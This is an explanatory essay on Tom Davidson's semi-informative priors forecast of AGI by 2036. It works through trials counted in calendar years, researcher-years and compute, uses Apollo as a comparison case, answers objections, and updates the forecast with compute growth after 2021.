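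Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) counts 65 failed years by 2021, with 15 years remaining to the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in 2022 alone is 1 ÷ (65 + 300), or 0.27%. The chance over all 15 years is 15 ÷ (15 + 65 + 299), or 4.0%. Davidson started a year earlier, with 64 failures and 16 years remaining, and got 4.2%.

Sixty-five years of failure lowered the annual chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/365, so the forecast depends mostly on the starting chance, p. Davidson estimated p from four comparisons.

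| Comparison | Implied first-trial probability |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Important technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

Davidson gave the most weight to ambitious technologies but described all four arguments as fairly weak. With p = 1/300, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years of research. A short version from Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the forecast, favored a chance of at least 5% in the first 50 years, which implies at least 1% by 2036. As p increases from 1/1000 to 1/100, Davidson's preferred range, the calendar-year forecast rises from 1.5% to 8.9%.

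### Counting people and compute instead of years

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand are working. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years the field has accumulated, and as a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop one AI system. About 70 successive rises of 1% double an input, and about 231 multiply it by ten, so an input that doubles every year produces about 70 trials a year.

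When the definition of a trial changes, the first-trial probability has to change too. For researcher-years, Davidson took 4.3% a year as the growth rate of a typical research field, which is the average for American research in the data of Bloom and colleagues. Davidson then set p so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as before. AI research was growing faster, at about 11% a year judging by its peer-reviewed papers. Growth of 4.3% gives 4.2 trials a year and growth of 11% gives 10.5, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years of failure count as 159 typical years and the 16 years ahead as 40. The forecast becomes 40 ÷ (40 + 159 + 299), or 8%.

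Faster growth in AI research also increases the number of past failures, which limits how much it raises the forecast. If research had grown at one constant rate since 1956 and kept growing at that rate, the forecast could not have exceeded 16 ÷ (16 + 64), or 20%, however high the rate. The forecast can exceed 20% only if growth speeds up or the count starts later.

To measure effort in compute, Davidson had to convert between researcher-years and compute. Over seven years, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of compute. The count of compute doublings started from the amount $1 bought in 1956 and ran to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected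 compute to become another 100 times cheaper by 2036, and the largest training run to cost $100 million by then in a cautious case and $100 billion in an aggressive one.

The table shows the number of trials that follow from those assumptions, with the first-trial probabilities that reproduce the results.

| Trial | First-trial probability | Trials, 1956–2020 | Trials, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
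|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1/300 | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% rise in total researcher-years | about 1/1,270 | about 670 | about 170 | 8% |
| 1% rise in the largest compute for one system | about 1/6,300 | about 4,090 | about 770 to 1,470 | 7% to 13% |

Davidson's final figure for compute, 15%, is higher because it also includes three estimates based on biology. The first assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers use about 10²⁴ operations, as many as a human brain performs in 30 years. The second assumes the same chance by about 10⁴¹ operations, the total performed by animals' nervous systems during evolution. It starts counting at 10²¹ operations, roughly two weeks of a brain's work, so it leaves out nearly all the failures since 1956. The third spreads the probability evenly over every tenfold increase between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations. Much of the gap between 15% and the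 figures for the other measures comes from these late starting points rather than from compute's growth.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine them, Davidson gave each measure an initial weight of 30% and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then shifted weight away from the views that had more strongly predicted AGI before 2021. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

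### Could dollars serve as trials?

A forecaster could define a trial as a 1% rise in total spending so far, but would first have to adjust for inflation. If prices rise 3% a year while the number of people and machines stays the same, using unadjusted dollars eventually adds about three trials a year. Falling chip prices cause an undercount instead. A developer that keeps the same budget for its largest training run completes no trials measured in dollars, but about 26 a year measured in compute.

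OpenAI's growth shows how much the unit matters. The table assumes that each total keeps growing at the rate given earlier for the company.

| Trial is a 1% rise in | Growth per year | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1.78-fold | 58 |
| Compute spending | 3-fold | 110 |
| Computing power | 4-fold | 139 |
| Effective compute | 12-fold | 250 |

A measure that gives more trials doesn't necessarily give a higher forecast, because each measure needs its own first-trial probability. Applying Davidson's approach for researcher-years to dollars would require the typical growth rate of research spending, adjusted for price changes. Davidson's compute trials already depend on a forecast of spending, because the size of the largest training run depends on its budget and the price of chips. Davidson also suggested defining a trial by a weighted combination of labor and compute, but did not estimate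 one. OpenAI's staff and computing power together would give about 115 trials a year with a weight of 0.7 on compute, and about 74 with a weight of 0.2.

### What Apollo implies as a reference case

Apollo was already part of the evidence for p, but only as the last part of a much longer effort. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's forecast, lists past successes of science and engineering, including the progress from no powered flight before 1900 to a Moon landing in 1969. These successes took 78 years on average. Davidson cut the estimate of p by a factor of three, partly because the list leaves out projects that failed.

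Treating Apollo as a project of its own gives a different forecast. Apollo took nine years from its start in 1960 to the first landing. If nine years gave even odds of success, p would be 1/10, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 16 ÷ (16 + 64 + 9), or 18%. By this measure, AI researchers had worked seven times as long as Apollo took without reaching their goal.

Apollo looks much slower when effort is measured in researcher-years. If the count begins with NASA's 10,800 scientists and engineers of 1960, the total reached about 525,000 person-years by 1968, a 49-fold increase, or about 390 trials. AI research had about 670 trials by 2020, less than twice as many. If AI research had even odds of producing AGI within its first 390 trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 168 ÷ (168 + 671 + 390), or 14%.

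Switching from calendar years to researcher-years doubles Davidson's central forecast but lowers one based on Apollo, because Apollo's staff grew even faster than AI's. Neither Apollo figure deserves much weight, because Apollo is a single case, remembered because it succeeded, and its engineers built on decades of earlier rocketry. Counting another 100,000 person-years for that earlier work would cut Apollo's trials from 390 to about 170. Measuring effort in compute would not solve these problems, since Apollo had no comparable input.

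### Was there ever a first trial?

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the idea "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear-cut first trial and that a first trial's probability can't be related to the success of all later ones. Indeed, nobody at Dartmouth made a discrete attempt at AGI that either succeeded or failed.

The length of a trial matters little if p, the chance that the first trial succeeds, is based on a judgment about a long period. A forecaster who thinks AGI had a 25% chance in the first century of effort will get nearly the same forecast by dividing that century into years or months, because p shrinks as the trials get shorter. The starting date also matters little when the trials are calendar years. With p = 1/300, Davidson got 4.8% by starting in 2000, 4.2% from 1956 and 2.3% from 1650. Starting in 5000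 BC gives 0.2%, but only if a year in ancient times counts as much as a year today. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress raises that to about 3%.

This reply is weaker for inputs that grow quickly. A late start raised the high estimate for researcher-years from 15% to 25%, because it removed hundreds of failures. Percentage trials also need a starting amount above zero, since any rise from zero is infinite. Davidson's choice of $1 of compute in 1956 is arbitrary, but starting from $100 would have raised that forecast by only about two percentage points.

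### Does each unit of effort have the same chance?

AGI was less likely to appear in 1957 than in 1990, since researchers had to build many other things first. Assuming a constant chance per trial leaves this out. Davidson tested the effect by splitting AGI into several independent tasks, all of them necessary, while keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with 100. It rose because success becomes less likely in the early years, so it must become more likely in the later years to keep the total at 25%.

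A forecast made from inputs alone depends on not knowing how many tasks remain. If independent tasks are still unsolved after 64 years, applying Laplace's rule to each gives a 20% chance of finishing by 2036 with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. This sensitivity is the strongest reason to doubt such a forecast. Knowing which problems remain can change it much more than switching from researcher-years to compute, and Davidson deliberately excluded that information.

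### Why a percentage, and why these inputs?

A forecaster could count each researcher-year as one trial, rather than each 1% rise in total researcher-years. Davidson rejected that because, in a field that grows exponentially, it concentrates most of the probability in a short period. Even after 1,000 years of failure by an ever-larger field, the forecaster would be just as confident of success in the next year.

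The argument for measuring growth in research by percentages comes from a standard economic model. In that model, past progress can make further progress easier or harder, within limits, but a 1% rise in total research always raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. If each 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to lead to AGI, so is each 1% rise in research. Assuming equal likelihood reflects ignorance about the scale of the task, and it makes the step from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years initially as promising as the step from 1 million to 10 million.

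Davidson used researchers, compute and years together, since the model doesn't determine which to count, and let past failures shift the weight between them. In one test, a forecaster started with equal weight on calendar years and on an aggressive compute measure that implied AGI would come sooner. By 2020 the compute measure's weight had fallen from 50% to 23%, and the combined forecast had fallen from 13% to 8.3%. The failure to build AGI so far is therefore some evidence against measures that predicted early success, but the initial weights are still a matter of judgment.

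### What has happened to the inputs since 2021

Compute grew far faster than Davidson's cautious case assumed. That case implies a largest training run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2036, but Grok 4's training had already taken about 5 × 10²⁶ by 2025. Developers had therefore completed about 750 of the 770 trials that Davidson expected over 16 years in the first five years. If the largest runs keep growing 5-fold a year, they will reach the level of the aggressive case around the end of 2029, seven years early.

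Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall 100-fold over 16 years, so that a dollar would buy about 1.33 times as much each year. That is close to the 1.3 that Berg and Ho used. Davidson's main error was in the assumption about spending. Price falls at that rate alone would have made the largest run about four times as big in five years, but it became about 1,700 times as big.

Growth in researchers is harder to check. Davidson assumed that the number of researchers in the field grew by 11% a year. OpenAI's staff more than doubled each year for a time, but some of those people came from rivals and so did not add to the field's total. A moderate error in Davidson's assumption would have changed the forecast little. In Davidson's calculations, assuming growth of 21% a year instead raises the probability of AGI from 8% to 11%.

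The rule can also account for the years that have since passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that the central forecast would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, but he used the growth expected in 2021. If the largest runs have grown 5-fold a year since Grok 4 and AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, the compute measure would have about 5,080 failures by then, and 2027 would add 162 trials. The chance of AGI in 2027 alone would be 162 ÷ (162 + 5,080 + 6,300), or 1.4%. The calendar-year measure gives 0.27%, about a fifth as much.

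Neither figure is a sensible forecast for 2027, because both leave out what AI can now do. In 2021, leaving out AI's abilities made near-term forecasts too high, as Davidson acknowledged, because AI systems were then far from AGI. By 2026, AI was doing much of the engineering in AI research, so leaving out its abilities now probably makes near-term forecasts too low.

The 2026 models from Cunningham and colleagues and from Tadepalli use some of the evidence that Davidson left out. Neither forecasts when AGI will arrive, so they complement Davidson's forecast more than they replace it. They also make effort harder to measure, because compute that runs AI researchers adds to labor as well as to computing.
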